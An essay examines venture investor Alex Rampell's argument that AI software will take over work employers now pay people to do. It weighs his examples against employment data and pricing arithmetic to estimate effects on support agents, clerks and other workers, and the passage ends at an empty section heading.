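# Alex Rampell on AI, job displacement and what happens to human workers

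## Who Alex Rampell is and why the argument concerns workers

Alex Rampell is a software entrepreneur turned investor and a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Rampell co-founded TrialPay, an advertising and payments startup, sold it to Visa for $116 million, and joined a16z a few months later, in 2015 (Primack, 2015, *Visa exec Alex Rampell joins Andreessen Horowitz as a general partner*). Rampell now leads the firm's $2.7 billion practice for software applications, according to the a16z profile *Alex Rampell*.

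Since 2024 Rampell has argued that AI lets a software company sell finished work as well as tools for doing it. Such a company competes for the money employers spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. Rampell addresses the argument to founders and investors and mostly discusses markets and prices, but it concerns workers because that money is largely their pay.

The fund profits if the argument is right. Rampell gave the best-known version of the argument in 2025 at a meeting for the firm's limited partners, the outside investors in its funds. The firm released the recording that October, and the episode notes, a16z's *Software is Eating Labor*, include a disclosure that the firm may hold stakes in the companies discussed. Rampell led the firm's investment in one of them, Salient, which sells AI that makes debt-collection calls. In a later talk, unofficially transcribed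 in Versolexis' *The AI opportunity that goes beyond models*, he called software that does a hired person's job the theme "I am personally most excited about".

A financial interest affects which parts of an argument are likely to have had careful attention, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. A venture fund makes its return when employers buy the product, and that return is the same whether they then dismiss people, keep them or hire more. So Rampell has much more reason to find out what customers will pay for than what happened to their staff.

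### From filing cabinets to finished work

Rampell's argument starts with what business software did before AI. In *Input Coffee, Output Code*, Rampell (2024) writes that most of it put paper records into a database and gave office workers a screen to view them. PeopleSoft and later Workday did this for personnel files, QuickBooks for ledgers, Epic and Cerner for medical charts, and Salesforce for the salesperson's Rolodex. Workers could find a record quickly and share it across an office, but someone still had to read it and act on it, for example by calling the customer or chasing the unpaid invoice.

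AI can take over that last part. A language model can read the record, work out what it calls for and carry it out, so the user of the database no longer has to be a person. Software that carries out a task by itself is called an AI agent. According to an automated summary of the talk *Software is Eating Labor* (2025), Rampell described software going "from being the filing cabinet to effectively operating on the filing cabinet".

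The argument extends to wages because the maker of a product that acts on records can charge for the action, not just for storage and access. Rampell's first examples are companies whose products already store the records. Workday could charge for conversations with employees about HR matters, Intuit for letters to customers who pay late, and Epic for checking on patients after appointments. The essay's title describes the same change from the cost side, with capital buying coffee, engineers and GPUs (the chips that run AI) to produce code that takes the role of labor.

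Many AI products don't fit this description, and Rampell treats them separately. A tool that takes notes in a video meeting runs on top of the meeting software. If its maker then builds a rival video service, it takes customers from another software company. By contrast, a tool that conducts the meeting does work that employers pay people to do. Rampell calls this kind of product a "net-new category" and finds it the most exciting.

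Rampell also gives a venture capitalist's explanation of why nobody built these companies earlier. Many trades spend so little on software that they could not support a large software company. From about 2010, some firms got around this by adding payments and lending to their products, as Toast did for restaurants and ServiceTitan did for heating and air-conditioning contractors. Rampell thinks AI lets companies make a bigger addition of the same sort. A profession may use little software beyond Excel and Word while wages are its main cost, so a company that can sell it some of the work has a large market where there used to be a tiny one.

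### The $300 billion and the $13 trillion

Rampell bases his argument in the 2025 talk on a comparison of software and labor spending. Customers worldwide spend about $300 billion a year on subscription software, while employers in the United States alone spend about $13 trillion a year on labor, or some 43 times as much.

One occupation illustrates the gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* gives 1,532,400 US jobs for 2025 and median pay of $50,670. If every clerk worked full time and earned the median, their pay would total about $78 billion, more than a quarter of the worldwide figure for subscription software.

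The figures are rather loose. The $13 trillion figure covers the whole US labor market, including roofers and dental hygienists, whose work software alone cannot do. The 2024 essay counts only white-collar labor, which it puts at "many, many trillions of dollars a year". In *AI Will Supercharge Modelbusters*, George and Rodriguez (2025), two colleagues at the firm, credit Rampell with a third figure, a $6 trillion market for white-collar services that is 20 times what the United States spends on enterprise software. That implies US software spending of $300 billion, the same number the talk used for the world. Rampell's basic point still holds, since wages are far larger than software budgets on any of these counts. But $13 trillion is a poor guide to how much paid work AI could take over, and $6 trillion is probably closer to what Rampell has in mind.

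Rampell also does not expect software revenue to grow from the first sum to the second, because buyers will not pay as much for software as they would pay a person. In the later talk, he gives the example of an optometry practice that advertises for a receptionist at $47,000 a year and spends around $500 a year on software. He is nearly certain that the practice would not pay $47,000 for a product that could do five of the eight duties in the advertisement. He suggests that the seller might try $20,000, but admits that the right price is "almost unknown". A rival could always offer the same thing for $19,999.

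Investors see this as a limit on how much money there is to make, but it also matters for workers. If the eight duties take equal time, the five that the software does for $20,000 account for about $29,000 of the receptionist's pay. So wherever software replaces paid work, the wages that employers stop paying will be larger than the software companies' revenue. Sales figures would then understate the loss to workers, though they would also suggest a loss that never happened wherever the software didn't replace paid work.

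### Why a seat usually stands for a worker

Business software companies usually charge per seat, meaning the customer pays for each person who uses the product. A customer with 100 support agents buys 100 seats. This worked well enough in the filing-cabinet era because a growing company hired more people, and each needed access.

Per-seat pricing suits AI badly. Suppose the seller adds an AI agent that settles half of all customer requests, and the customer cuts its support staff from 100 agents to 50. The product is now much more useful, but the seller's revenue from that customer has halved. Rampell's colleagues Makarov, da Costa and Pinero (2024) write in *AI Is Driving A Shift Towards Outcome-Based Pricing* that if AI can handle a sizable share of support, companies will need far fewer agents "and therefore fewer Zendesk software seats".

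The alternative is outcome-based pricing, in which the customer pays for a finished result, such as a resolved support request, however many people are involved. Usage-based pricing instead charges for whatever the software consumes or attempts. Decagon, which sells AI agents for customer support, offers both, so a customer can pay for every conversation or only for those that solve the problem. Under outcome-based pricing, the seller bears the cost of failures. Most AI startups have such costs because they pay a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic every time their product runs.

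George and Rodriguez think outcome-based pricing has worked best for clearly bounded tasks. They say the profit comes from the gap between what a human costs and what it costs to complete the task with AI. Older software companies are also changing, but more slowly, because they have per-seat revenue to protect. Zendesk, which charged $115 a month per support agent in 2024, has kept pushing its customers toward paying for "verified resolutions", according to Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge*.

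The move away from per-seat pricing is the best evidence in the argument that Rampell expects some employers to need fewer people. Vendors would not have to abandon that pricing if the number of seats were not going to fall. According to the essay, a business will need "fewer (if any!) seats". But fewer seats does not necessarily mean fewer jobs, since an employer who moves ten support agents into sales cancels ten support seats without dismissing anyone.

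### Did headcount really stay the same?

Rampell writes that "Bill the HR clerk or Sally the accounting clerk" once fetched the files, while "William and Sarah in IT" now make sure that everyone has access to the system. Yet he says accounting and HR headcount is "the same". In his account, AI is a clean break because decades of software did not change the number of workers, and software is only now beginning to do their jobs.

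The names seem to be a joke. Bill is short for William and Sally is a pet form of Sarah, so the clerks who used to fetch the files have apparently moved to IT under their full names. If so, Rampell is describing reallocation, in which an employer moves people whose tasks were automated into other work. That outcome is good for Bill and Sally, but Rampell gives no figures for how many clerks it happened to.

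US employment figures for bookkeeping clerks do not fit the claim. These clerks held about 2 million jobs in 2002, 1,663,800 in 2023 (the national figure in O*NET OnLine's *Oregon Employment Trends*) and the 1,532,400 mentioned above in 2025. The number fell by nearly a quarter in 23 years, while the US economy grew a great deal and presumably had more transactions to record. A separate household survey, which counts only full-time employees, also shows a decline early in the period. In FRED's *Employed full time* series from that survey, the number of clerks fell from 1,112,000 in 2000 to 1,004,000 in 2004, though a recession in 2001 may explain much of the drop.

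In the 2023 edition of its projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 1,579,900 bookkeeping jobs in 2033. The 2025 count is already below that, and the bureau now projects a further loss of 85,600 jobs by 2035. I would not rely heavily on the two-year change, since the bureau sometimes revises its methods and occupational categories.

Rampell's claim was about whole departments, and bookkeeping clerks are only one part of an accounting department. Total headcount could have held steady if companies hired accountants and analysts while cutting clerks. The clerk figures don't rule that out, and they don't cover HR. Software is also only one possible cause of the decline, since companies moved bookkeeping to outside firms and other countries too. But the figures do undermine the idea that software merely stored records without affecting the people who worked with it, because employment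 of bookkeeping clerks was falling long before AI agents arrived.

Nearly a quarter of these jobs were lost while software served only as a filing cabinet. Software that does the work itself might well go further, which supports Rampell's view that it could capture money now spent on wages. But because bookkeeping jobs were already declining, a fall after 2023 is weak evidence of anything new.

### "Replace or augment"

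In the essay, Rampell writes that software companies can now charge for "quasi humans to replace or augment the humans" who used to work on the records. The difference between replacing and augmenting matters much more to those workers than to the companies selling the software. Replacement means AI does work that an employer used to pay a person to do, and the employer needs fewer people for it. Augmentation means AI lets a person do more or better work while keeping the job.

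Rampell expects customers to need fewer seats, but a few paragraphs later in the same essay denies that this is the end of white-collar work, partly because AI will meet demand that human workers never could. Rampell suggests that AI might make people ten times more productive, which sounds like augmentation but isn't necessarily. If a department of ten becomes ten times more productive, it can do ten times the work, or one person can do the old amount. Which happens depends on how much more of the work people want, which the technology doesn't determine.

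Sales figures don't show how many people customers employ either. Under per-seat pricing, an outsider could at least guess the number of staff from the number of seats. Outcome-based pricing removes that clue, because a bill for 10,000 resolved requests is the same whether the customer employs 200 support agents or none.

Suppose the optometry practice buys the software for $20,000 and uses it for five of the receptionist's eight duties. The software company receives the same $20,000 whatever happens to the receptionist's job, so the sale is little guide to the effect on workers. The practice might withdraw the job advertisement, eliminating a job without dismissing anyone. It might hire someone part-time for the other three duties. Or it might fill the post as planned, and the new receptionist would spend less of the day on the phone and more of it with patients.

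## The case that AI does work nobody was hired to do

Rampell is optimistic about AI doing a receptionist's work because, he argues, the employer often had no receptionist to replace. In his account, much of what AI takes on is unmet demand, work that customers would pay for but nobody does because people are too expensive, too scarce or needed too briefly. An employer who buys software for such work gets something new, and nobody loses a job.

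Rampell puts this most simply in a conversation with David Haber, another general partner at the firm, published as *Why AI moats still matter (and how they've changed)*. He says there are many tasks he would happily hire somebody to do for a dollar. No person has ever been available at that price, but software now is. His example is a bank that gives every customer a "personal friend" to talk to each day about money. For a bank with 80 million customers, ten minutes a day with each would take more than 1.6 million full-time staff. No bank has ever hired for that, so hardly any such jobs could be lost, though the software would presumably also answer some questions that now go to a call center.

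Rampell compares this to taxis. People who would never have bothered to find a taxi 20 years ago now take an Uber, because it is cheap and easy to arrange. The comparison supports the claim that people use far more of a service once it becomes cheaper and easier to use. But unlike the extra Uber rides, which created work for drivers, the extra conversations at the bank would create very little work for anyone.

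### When training takes longer than the shortage

Shortages usually correct themselves because higher prices lead producers to make more, which brings prices back down. In the 2024 essay, Rampell argues that skilled labor responds too slowly for this to work. If hospitals paid nurses five times as much from tomorrow, a few might come out of retirement, but most of the new nurses would first need three years of nursing school. A hospital that needs a surge of nurses this week can't get them by raising pay.

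Sometimes the demand for workers ends before anyone could finish training. Rampell's first example is the mortgage market of 2021, when low interest rates created a rush of work for brokers that ended as rates went up. His second is Delta Air Lines, which cancelled thousands of flights in July 2024 after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Rampell guesses that the airline needed tens of thousands of trained support staff in the aftermath. It could not have trained them in time, and it would have been absurd to keep them on the payroll for years in case of such a week. Few people, meanwhile, will spend years learning a skill that employers need twice a year.

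Rampell infers from this that AI will create new "AI jobs" that the cost of human workers or intermittent demand had made impossible. He means work done by AI, which "will always show up to work", learns instantly and fills the gap that human workers leave, rather than jobs for people who build or supervise AI. Rampell offers this as a reason to think that white-collar work is not ending. That is a fair point about the work, but it is much less reassuring for white-collar workers. If AI had answered the phones, Delta's stranded passengers would have got through sooner, but Delta would still not have hired anyone.

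Delta is the best of the three examples, because nobody could have done the extra work in time. The nurses are a weaker case. *How AI is Transforming Labor Markets* (Rampell, Strange and Haber, 2024) puts the pay of US nurses at over $600 billion a year and the market for nursing software at almost zero. But software can't do most of a nurse's job. remio's *Software Eats Labor*, a software vendor's retelling of Rampell's 2025 talk, acknowledges that an AI nurse can't perform CPR and suggests that it could call patients after an operation and track their symptoms. That would help a little with a shortage, either by freeing nurses from those calls or by reaching patients nobody calls now.

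The mortgage example only partly supports this case. Lenders hired many people during the boom and dismissed many of them when it ended, so some of the demand that looks unmet was actually met by short-term hires. If AI handles the next boom, those temporary jobs won't appear. A shortage of brokers also lets existing brokers ask for more money, and they would lose that chance if software filled the gap immediately, even if they all kept their jobs.

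### What Salient offers besides a lower price

In the 2025 talk, Rampell gave reasons for using AI other than saving money. The automated summary of a16z's recording lists four: AI handles brief peaks in demand, takes over demoralizing work, follows the law more reliably and speaks many languages.

Salient, the debt-collection company, illustrates most of them. Its AI agents call people who have fallen behind on their car loans, tell them what they owe and take payments. Human collectors find this work miserable and often quit. The law also restricts what a collector can say to a borrower, so a lender has to trust each employee to comply on every call. Rampell thinks a lender can be more certain when it can "program effectively a robot to conduct the entire call end-to-end". He seems a little too confident, because a language model does not follow a script as strictly as older software did.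 But a lender can at least test one system thoroughly instead of training hundreds of people.

The case for unmet demand is strongest in languages. A regional lender with a dozen borrowers who speak Tagalog would never employ a collector just for them. In the conversation with Haber, Rampell says the customer's problem is that it can't call people in Mandarin or Cantonese about their loans. Haber says Salient's agents can speak 50 languages and work around the clock.

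Brief peaks in demand are harder to classify, because people do get paid for short seasonal jobs. The summary's example is customer support on Black Friday, which AI could handle without the retailer hiring seasonal staff and letting them go afterward. One interviewee in Fortune (2026) says that hiring and firing are "full of friction", while a company can add AI workers almost instantly at any hour. The interviewee draws the opposite conclusion from Rampell's from the same fact, treating it as a reason to prefer AI workers to human workers in general.

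The arguments about demoralizing work and legal certainty are about how AI compares with people who already make the calls, not about unmet demand. A lender who buys Salient for either reason probably intends to employ fewer of those people. Haber makes a similar comparison when he says that lenders collect noticeably more with Salient than with human staff. Losing a job that people keep quitting may be no tragedy, but AI would still be replacing the workers who do it.

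Rampell and the firm have not described such products consistently. The 2024 essay ends with the claim that software is only beginning to eat labor and to augment it. The firm's official notes to the later talk, which it released in January 2026, don't mention augmentation. They describe one of three investment themes as new categories in which software "directly replaces labor".

Rampell's more recent wording is closer to the notes. In an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, he discusses Salient and then says that the very fast revenue growth of such companies largely depends on "doing the job that people would do before". The quotation comes from a machine transcript in StationLM's *Alex Rampell on Venture at Scale and Founder Incentives* (2026).

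### Eve and the $1,000 case

Rampell's better example is Eve, which sells AI software to plaintiffs' lawyers and has Haber on its board. These lawyers usually work on contingency, taking a share of the money if they win and nothing if they lose. They have a strong reason to automate because they get the same fee for less effort, whereas lawyers who bill by the hour lose income when the work goes faster.

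In the interview, Rampell asks whether such a lawyer would take a case that is certain to win $1,000. He answers "absolutely not", because it isn't worth the lawyer's time. The case becomes worth taking once software does most of the work.

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that the lawyer keeps a third of the award, or $333, and the case needs ten hours of work that cost the firm $150 each. The firm would spend $1,500 to earn $333, so it turns the client away even though it would certainly win. If software does nine of the ten hours, the firm's labor cost drops to $150. Before the cost of the software, the firm then makes $183 on the case, and the smallest award worth pursuing falls from $4,500 to $450.

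Cases between those two amounts are entirely unmet demand. The injured person had a good claim but couldn't get a lawyer, and no paralegal was working on the file. AI seems to be helping firms take some of these cases. According to TBPN Digest's *Eve raises to bring AI agents to law firms* (2025), Eve went from 13 customers to nearly 500 in a year, and its software lets firms accept cases with smaller potential fees. It also helps them answer the other side's requests for evidence faster, which pushes defendants to settle earlier.

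An article from a16z goes further and says this kind of law has "no upper limit on consumption". That can't be literally true, since people suffer only so many injuries and courts can hear only so many cases. But the market could still be many times its present size.

But Eve also works on the large cases. Its chief executive, Jayanth Madheswaran, says in Artificial Lawyer's *Maybe Small Law is the Real Hope for Legal Transformation* (2025) that a personal injury case can involve 10,000 pages of medical records, and that Eve can do in minutes what might take 100 hours by hand. Firms were already taking cases like that and paying people to read the records. In the invented example, every case above $4,500 loses nine hours of paid work. A firm that had 100 of them would need 1,000 to keep its staff as busy.

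People close to Eve describe different effects on staffing. Haber says that a firm that becomes five times more efficient can take on five times as many clients, which would leave the amount of human work unchanged. Madheswaran similarly describes firms growing "with the same number of lawyers", though that doesn't cover the paralegals and assistants who did much of the reading. Rampell is more hopeful and imagines a firm that handles five or even a hundred times as many cases and hires three more people. But he also imagines a lawyer who can practice alone because Eve does the work of the staff the lawyer would otherwise have needed. The same product could lead to any of these outcomes, and which is most common depends on how much demand grows.

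### The employee "that I cannot hire"

Rampell generalizes from Eve with a price comparison. A customer who previously spent nothing on software buys a software product for $20,000 instead of employing someone at $80,000 a year "that I cannot hire". His optimism depends entirely on the customer being unable to hire that person.

Suppose a law firm advertised the $80,000 post and found nobody, so the work was going undone. It buys the software for $20,000 and gets the work done, with as many employees as before. A second firm, which filled the post last year, buys the same software, dismisses the employee and saves $60,000 a year. The software company earns the same from both firms.

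The first firm is at least as good a customer as the second. If it was willing to pay $80,000 for the work and gets it for $20,000, it is at least $60,000 better off, and it has nobody to dismiss. Sellers therefore have a commercial reason to start with employers who have vacancies, and Rampell says that in many cases they are "just responding to help-wanted ads".

The optometrist's receptionist is the fullest example. According to the automated summary of the 2025 version, the practice offers $45,000 for the job, software costs about $500 a year, and AI can do eight of the ten duties. remio gives the same pay and the same eight duties, which include arguing with insurance companies and calling patients so they don't miss appointments. The software company admits that its software can't open and close the shop. The later talk gives slightly different pay and a slightly different number of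 duties, so the figures are best read as an illustration rather than a record of one sale.

remio adds that the post had been open for six months. No other account of the talk includes this detail, which is unfortunate because the example depends on it. If it's right, the software displaced no receptionist. It may even have helped the existing staff, who had presumably spent half a year answering the phone between patients.

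Even so, the practice might have filled the post at $50,000, even though it couldn't at $45,000. Employers who can't find staff normally have to consider paying more, and this one no longer does. Nobody gets dismissed, but a job that would have existed at a higher wage never appears.

Help-wanted ads are also a poor sign of unmet demand, because most of them are for replacing somebody who left. Receptionists retire, move away or find better jobs, so employers eventually advertise nearly every filled post. A company that sold its software only to employers with vacancies could therefore shrink an occupation a great deal over ten or fifteen years without causing any dismissals. Haber seems to mean established teams when he says the software is in many cases "actually replacing labor". He argues that a customer who has moved a team out becomes more dependent on the product, because going back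 might mean hiring the team again.

The $13 trillion that Rampell presents to investors is in tension with this argument, because it counts only what employers pay people who have jobs. It excludes empty posts, the $1,000 case that no lawyer would take and the personal banker whom no bank ever hired. Unmet demand could be a very large market, but the national wage bill does not measure it. If software companies do capture a large part of current labor spending, most of that money will have to come from work that people are paid to do now.

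## Which jobs Rampell expects to shrink first, and where the workers might go

Rampell's clearest statement about which of those jobs will go comes from about four minutes of a 20VC podcast episode, *a16z's $15BN Fundraise with Alex Rampell* (2026). The episode came out on 12 January 2026, and a16z republished it the same day. Rampell and the interviewer, Harry Stebbings, talked mostly about venture capital, and Stebbings raised jobs only near the end, about an hour in. StationLM's machine transcript garbles several names, so the exact wording of the quotations is a little uncertain.

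### From "not sure" to "decimated"

Stebbings began with a forecast by a friend, the software investor Jason Lemkin, that this would be the year when job losses from AI became clear in labor markets and people began to demonize technology leaders. Rampell was "not sure about that", but expected it "in certain areas for sure". His examples of jobs at risk came from sorting software companies by how badly AI could hurt them. A company that needs fewer Zendesk licenses probably needs fewer support staff, and someone who gets a logo from ChatGPT may not need a graphic designer. Otherwise he expected people to shift into other jobs, as he thinks they always have when technology changed.

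Stebbings objected that Decagon was already clearing out customer support, and he began to make a similar point about Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. Rampell didn't disagree, but said the effect wouldn't be uniform. He said Zendesk's users will probably go away, so that labor market "might get decimated". Later he said the number of people doing tedious legal work would "fall off a cliff".

Rampell had already said that companies would probably need fewer support staff, though his second answer sounds much gloomier than his first. More importantly, he agreed that support jobs would go but never returned to Lemkin's date of 2026, so his forecast is hard to check against any one year's figures.

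*Narrative Violation*, which his own firm, a16z, produced with the support-software company Pylon, is more optimistic. It argues that AI helps the people who support business customers and doesn't replace them. Both views could be right, because Rampell's examples are airline passengers and people buying shoes, whose questions are presumably simpler and more alike than those of business customers. But Rampell didn't limit "decimated" to consumer support, and Pylon has a commercial interest in telling support teams that they will keep their jobs.

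### Zendesk's $1.4 million customer

Zendesk sells software that support agents use to track customers' requests. According to the automated summary of a16z's recording of the 2025 talk, Rampell imagined a company that pays $1.4 million a year for it. If AI answers every question, that company needs no user licenses, and Zendesk's revenue from it falls to zero.

The customer in the example probably has 1,000 agents. a16z (2024) gives the price of a seat as $115 a month, so 1,000 seats cost $1.38 million a year. If each agent earns $40,000 (an assumed figure), their pay totals $40 million a year, about 29 times what their employer spends on the software. Rampell says the fall to zero "would be very bad", meaning for Zendesk.

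On The a16z Show's *Atlassian CEO on the SaaS Apocalypse, AI Agents & What Comes Next* (2026), released in March, Rampell said that a Zendesk customer using AI agents from Decagon or its rival Sierra might need "potentially zero" seats today. He didn't name a customer that had reached zero, which is the extreme case. If AI settled 90% of requests and left the hardest 10%, which took twice as long as the average request, a company that started with 1,000 human agents would still need 200.

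### Safe software, exposed clerks

In the March episode, Rampell said he judges whether a software company is in danger by whether the people in the seats use its software to produce their work. Support agents work in Zendesk, so Zendesk loses seats when AI takes over their work. General Electric pays Workday for all of its employees, 340,000 by Rampell's figure, but hardly any of them do their jobs in Workday. AI could do a lot of GE's HR work without changing the number of seats much.

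This is a sensible way to value software companies, but it doesn't carry over well to jobs. Rampell told Stebbings that he was talking about software, then applied the argument to people, with Zendesk as his example. The argument works for Zendesk but not for Workday. When GE hires someone, a person in HR calls the new employee's former employers to check references, and Rampell expects Workday to make those calls. He also expects QuickBooks to chase unpaid invoices, so that businesses don't have to hire someone to do it. The clerks who now do this work may be about as exposed as support agents, even though Rampell thinks the companies that make their software are fine.

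The other guest on the episode, Atlassian's chief executive Mike Cannon-Brookes, drew a distinction that fits jobs better, and Rampell called it "a great framing". Some work arrives at a roughly fixed rate. Customers ask a certain number of questions, and a company that answers them ten times faster doesn't get ten times as many. Other work, such as marketing and software development, has no such limit because the company can always think of more to do. Cannon-Brookes said he would probably use the gain in that kind of work to produce more.

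On this view, support agents are at risk because customers have a limited number of questions, while designers have a decent chance of staying busy. Rampell has given different answers about designers. In his conversation with Haber, he says Adobe will sell fewer seats if companies need fewer designers, but in the March episode he says it could sell more or fewer. The outlook for legal work depends on the employer. Cannon-Brookes groups Atlassian's lawyers with support staff because the company has a limited number of leases and contracts, whereas a plaintiffs' firm that uses Eve can look for more clients.

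The table gives Rampell's expectations for six kinds of work. For collections and reception, he describes what the software can do but does not forecast how many jobs will remain.

| Work | What Rampell expects | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Far fewer people; the labor market "might get decimated" | StationLM |
| Tedious legal work | The number of people doing it falls sharply | StationLM |
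| Graphic design | Perhaps fewer designers, though Adobe could sell more seats or fewer | StationLM; The a16z Show |
| Debt collection | AI conducts entire calls | a16z |
| Reception | AI does much of the job, often for employers who can't hire anyone | Haber and Rampell |
| Wealth management | AI affects it least of a bank's businesses; more hiring of people who are good with clients | StationLM |

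### Flowers, birthdays and golf

After agreeing with Stebbings about support jobs, Rampell discussed what employers might do with the workers. If United Airlines needed fewer support agents because AI answered passengers' questions, it could give its best travelers a personal human who is nice to them and remembers their birthdays, and those travelers would buy more first-class tickets. Rampell said that in United's place he might move some of the support staff into such work.

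He took the idea from Tony Hsieh, who ran the online shoe retailer Zappos and thought companies should treat support as a source of revenue rather than a cost. Rampell retold a story in which Zappos sent flowers to a caller who had just been through something terrible (he thinks her husband had died). He thinks more companies could focus on gestures like this once AI handles routine support.

He also described a talk he gave to JPMorgan executives, who asked which part of the bank AI would affect least. He answered wealth management. Clients hope for good returns, but they are really paying for the relationship with the person who looks after them. So he expects such businesses to hire more people with high emotional intelligence who are "good at playing golf with people", because such people bring in customers.

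This is why Rampell thinks retraining might not mean learning to code. A support agent today looks up an answer in a knowledge base and types it into an email, "with lots of typos". AI can do both parts for almost nothing. The agent could instead learn how to get to know a valuable customer, visit them and work out when to send flowers.

He is probably right that coding offers workers little protection. In *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, Newton (2026) interviewed Clara Shih, who ran a group at Meta that built AI agents for businesses. Product development had needed researchers, designers, product managers and three kinds of engineers, but Shih saw agents reduce the work until one or two people could produce a working prototype. Newton also interviewed the founder Eugenia Kuyda, who had stopped hiring junior engineers.

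The examples of social work are weaker than they look, though. Zappos learned of the customer's loss because a person was on the phone with her about an order. If AI takes that call, nobody at the company learns of the loss unless the software reports it, and software that can do that could also order the flowers. Birthdays are an even weaker example, because databases have always been good at storing dates.

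Rampell also wants AI to do some of this relationship work. He imagines a "personal friend" for every JPMorgan Chase customer, and that friend is software. He presumably expects the bank to give its richest clients a person and everyone else an AI. A bank could easily work like that, but the human jobs would then depend on a small group of customers.

### How many agents could an airline keep?

An invented example shows how quickly such jobs run out. An airline has 1,000 support agents, and AI takes over the work of 800. The airline moves all 800 into personal service, where each looks after 200 travelers and costs $60,000 a year. To cover that cost, it needs 160,000 travelers who each bring in an extra $300 of profit a year. If the airline keeps ten cents of each additional dollar in fares, each traveler has to spend another $3,000 a year on flights because of the personal service. Some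 business travelers might, but if 10,000 of them do, the airline has work for only 50 of the 800 agents.

The same calculation looks worse for the whole country. Ramp (2025) cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics count of 1.9 million Americans in customer service roles in 2024. If AI did half their work and all the displaced workers moved into personal service on these terms, they would look after 190 million customers at a cost of $57 billion a year. This isn't strictly impossible, since one person can be a valued customer of several companies, but a company's best customers are by definition a minority, and an agent who spends all day on 200 ordinary ones won't bring in enough to cover the salary.

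Rampell says United would keep people because it would be making more money and would no longer have the old support costs. But that doesn't give the airline a reason to spend the savings on staff instead of paying them to shareholders or cutting fares. And if personal attention sold enough first-class tickets to pay for itself, United could have hired people to provide it before AI.

AI changes the calculation a little. The displaced agents already know the booking system, so moving them costs less than hiring new people. With AI handling the rebookings and paperwork, each agent could look after more travelers, which would make the job more profitable for the airline but also mean it needs fewer agents. Once every airline's software answers questions well, pleasant staff may be one of the few ways left for an airline to stand out.

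Another reason to keep some agents is that, as Haber points out, replacing a team makes an employer depend on the software. He thinks it is an open question whether switching products or rehiring the team would be harder. Rampell told Stebbings that the best companies have "hostages, not customers". An employer could protect itself by keeping enough experienced agents to rebuild the team if the vendor raised its price. That might save a few dozen jobs out of 1,000.

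Reallocation also depends on the agents working for the company whose customers they serve, and many don't. In the conversation with Haber, Rampell imagines JPMorgan hiring an outsourcing company such as Infosys or Tata to run a call center with 100,000 people. In his good scenario for Tata, it adds AI, no longer needs the 100,000 people and makes far more money from the same contract. In his bad scenario, the bank takes the work back or gives it to a startup, and Tata loses the contract. The outcome for the people answering the phones is much the same in both scenarios. JPMorgan doesn't employ them, so it can't reallocate them, and few are likely to move into jobs such as playing golf with its wealthy clients.

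Before joining Meta, Shih ran Salesforce's customer service product and then its AI business, where she led the launch of its AI agents. She used to say that automating rote work would free support staff for higher-order tasks, but she told Newton that this has "primarily not been true". She gives no figures, and she now runs a nonprofit for entry-level workers, so she has a reason to stress the problem. Still, she is contradicting the sales pitch for products she built, which makes her more believable than a vendor repeating it.

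Shih's account of Meta also points to people whom reallocation to other jobs can't help because they were never hired. As the AI agents improved, she began taking down advertisements for entry-level jobs because she no longer thought she needed to fill them.

None of this contradicts what Rampell said. He told Stebbings that he "would not be surprised" to see smart companies reallocate people, and that there will "sometimes" be an opportunity to do it. He didn't say that most companies would do this, or that most displaced workers would be reallocated. If one airline in ten kept one agent in ten, his prediction would be correct, and 99% of the displaced agents would still need to find work elsewhere.

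### What Rampell has said about wages and policy

Rampell discusses wages as a cost to employers, as with the receptionist's salary or the nurses who might earn five times as much. Neither his 2024 essay nor the exchange with Stebbings covers what a support agent would earn in a new job, and neither mentions unemployment benefits, public retraining programs or income support. The new pay matters a good deal to his argument, because a support agent who becomes a wealth manager has probably done very well, while one who sends birthday cards for less than the old salary hasn't.

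He may have discussed these things elsewhere. He posts on X and has appeared on many other programs. These appearances include a January 2026 interview about founders (a16z, *Alex Rampell on TBPN*, 2026) and a September conversation about payments that a16z lists among its podcasts.

Others close to the industry have addressed the subject directly. Shih disagrees with Andrew Yang, who advises her nonprofit, about universal basic income. Rampell's colleague David George wrote an essay, covered by Fortune (2026) in May, rejecting the idea of an AI "job apocalypse", though Rampell may not share his views.

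Rampell comes closest to discussing policy at the end of the conversation with Haber, when he criticizes Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress. He jokes that Khanna is trying to eliminate AI and wants to turn the area back into tangerine farms. His serious point, about unmet demand, is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks every job will disappear. But it doesn't help the support agents, because companies could already afford their work, and Rampell himself expects their jobs to go.

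## What the evidence says about job losses, new work and pay

Rampell expects customer support to shrink, but he expects new demand to be enough for white-collar work as a whole to survive. If AI helps each worker produce k times as much and a company sells m times as much, the company needs m/k times as many workers, so it adds workers only if m is greater than k.

If a firm of 100 people becomes five times as productive (k = 5) and its sales triple, it needs 3/5 of its staff, or 60 people. If its sales grow sixfold, it needs 6/5, or 120 people. Sales here means the amount of work sold, such as cases or calls, because revenue also depends on price. The firm is growing fast in both cases, so an outsider can't tell from sales growth alone whether it is adding or cutting staff.

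How much sales grow depends largely on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose wages are the firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, cutting the price to a fifth of what it was. If demand has a constant price elasticity of ε (a measure of how strongly buyers respond to price), sales grow by a factor of m = k^ε and headcount changes by a factor of k^(ε − 1), so headcount grows only if ε is above 1. Sales grow sixfold if the elasticity is about 1.1, but only threefold if it is about 0.7. If the firm keeps some of the saving as profit, the price falls less, and buyers have to be more responsive to produce the same growth.

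The plaintiffs' lawyers who use Eve might have demand like that. Customer support probably doesn't, because the number of questions is roughly fixed. If m stayed at 1 while k rose to 5, only 20 of 100 agents would remain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.8 million American customer service representatives in 2024, so even a 10% fall would eliminate about 280,000 jobs. Ramp attributed a much lower figure, 1.9 million, to the bureau.

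Measured productivity gains are much smaller than fivefold. Fortune (2026) describes a study of more than 5,000 support agents in which an AI assistant raised hourly productivity by 14%. The gain is 15% in the version published in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan. At k = 1.15, a call center can keep all its staff by handling 15% more requests. The assistant in the study helped people answer requests, but software that settles requests without a person could push k much higher.

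### Where call center workers went

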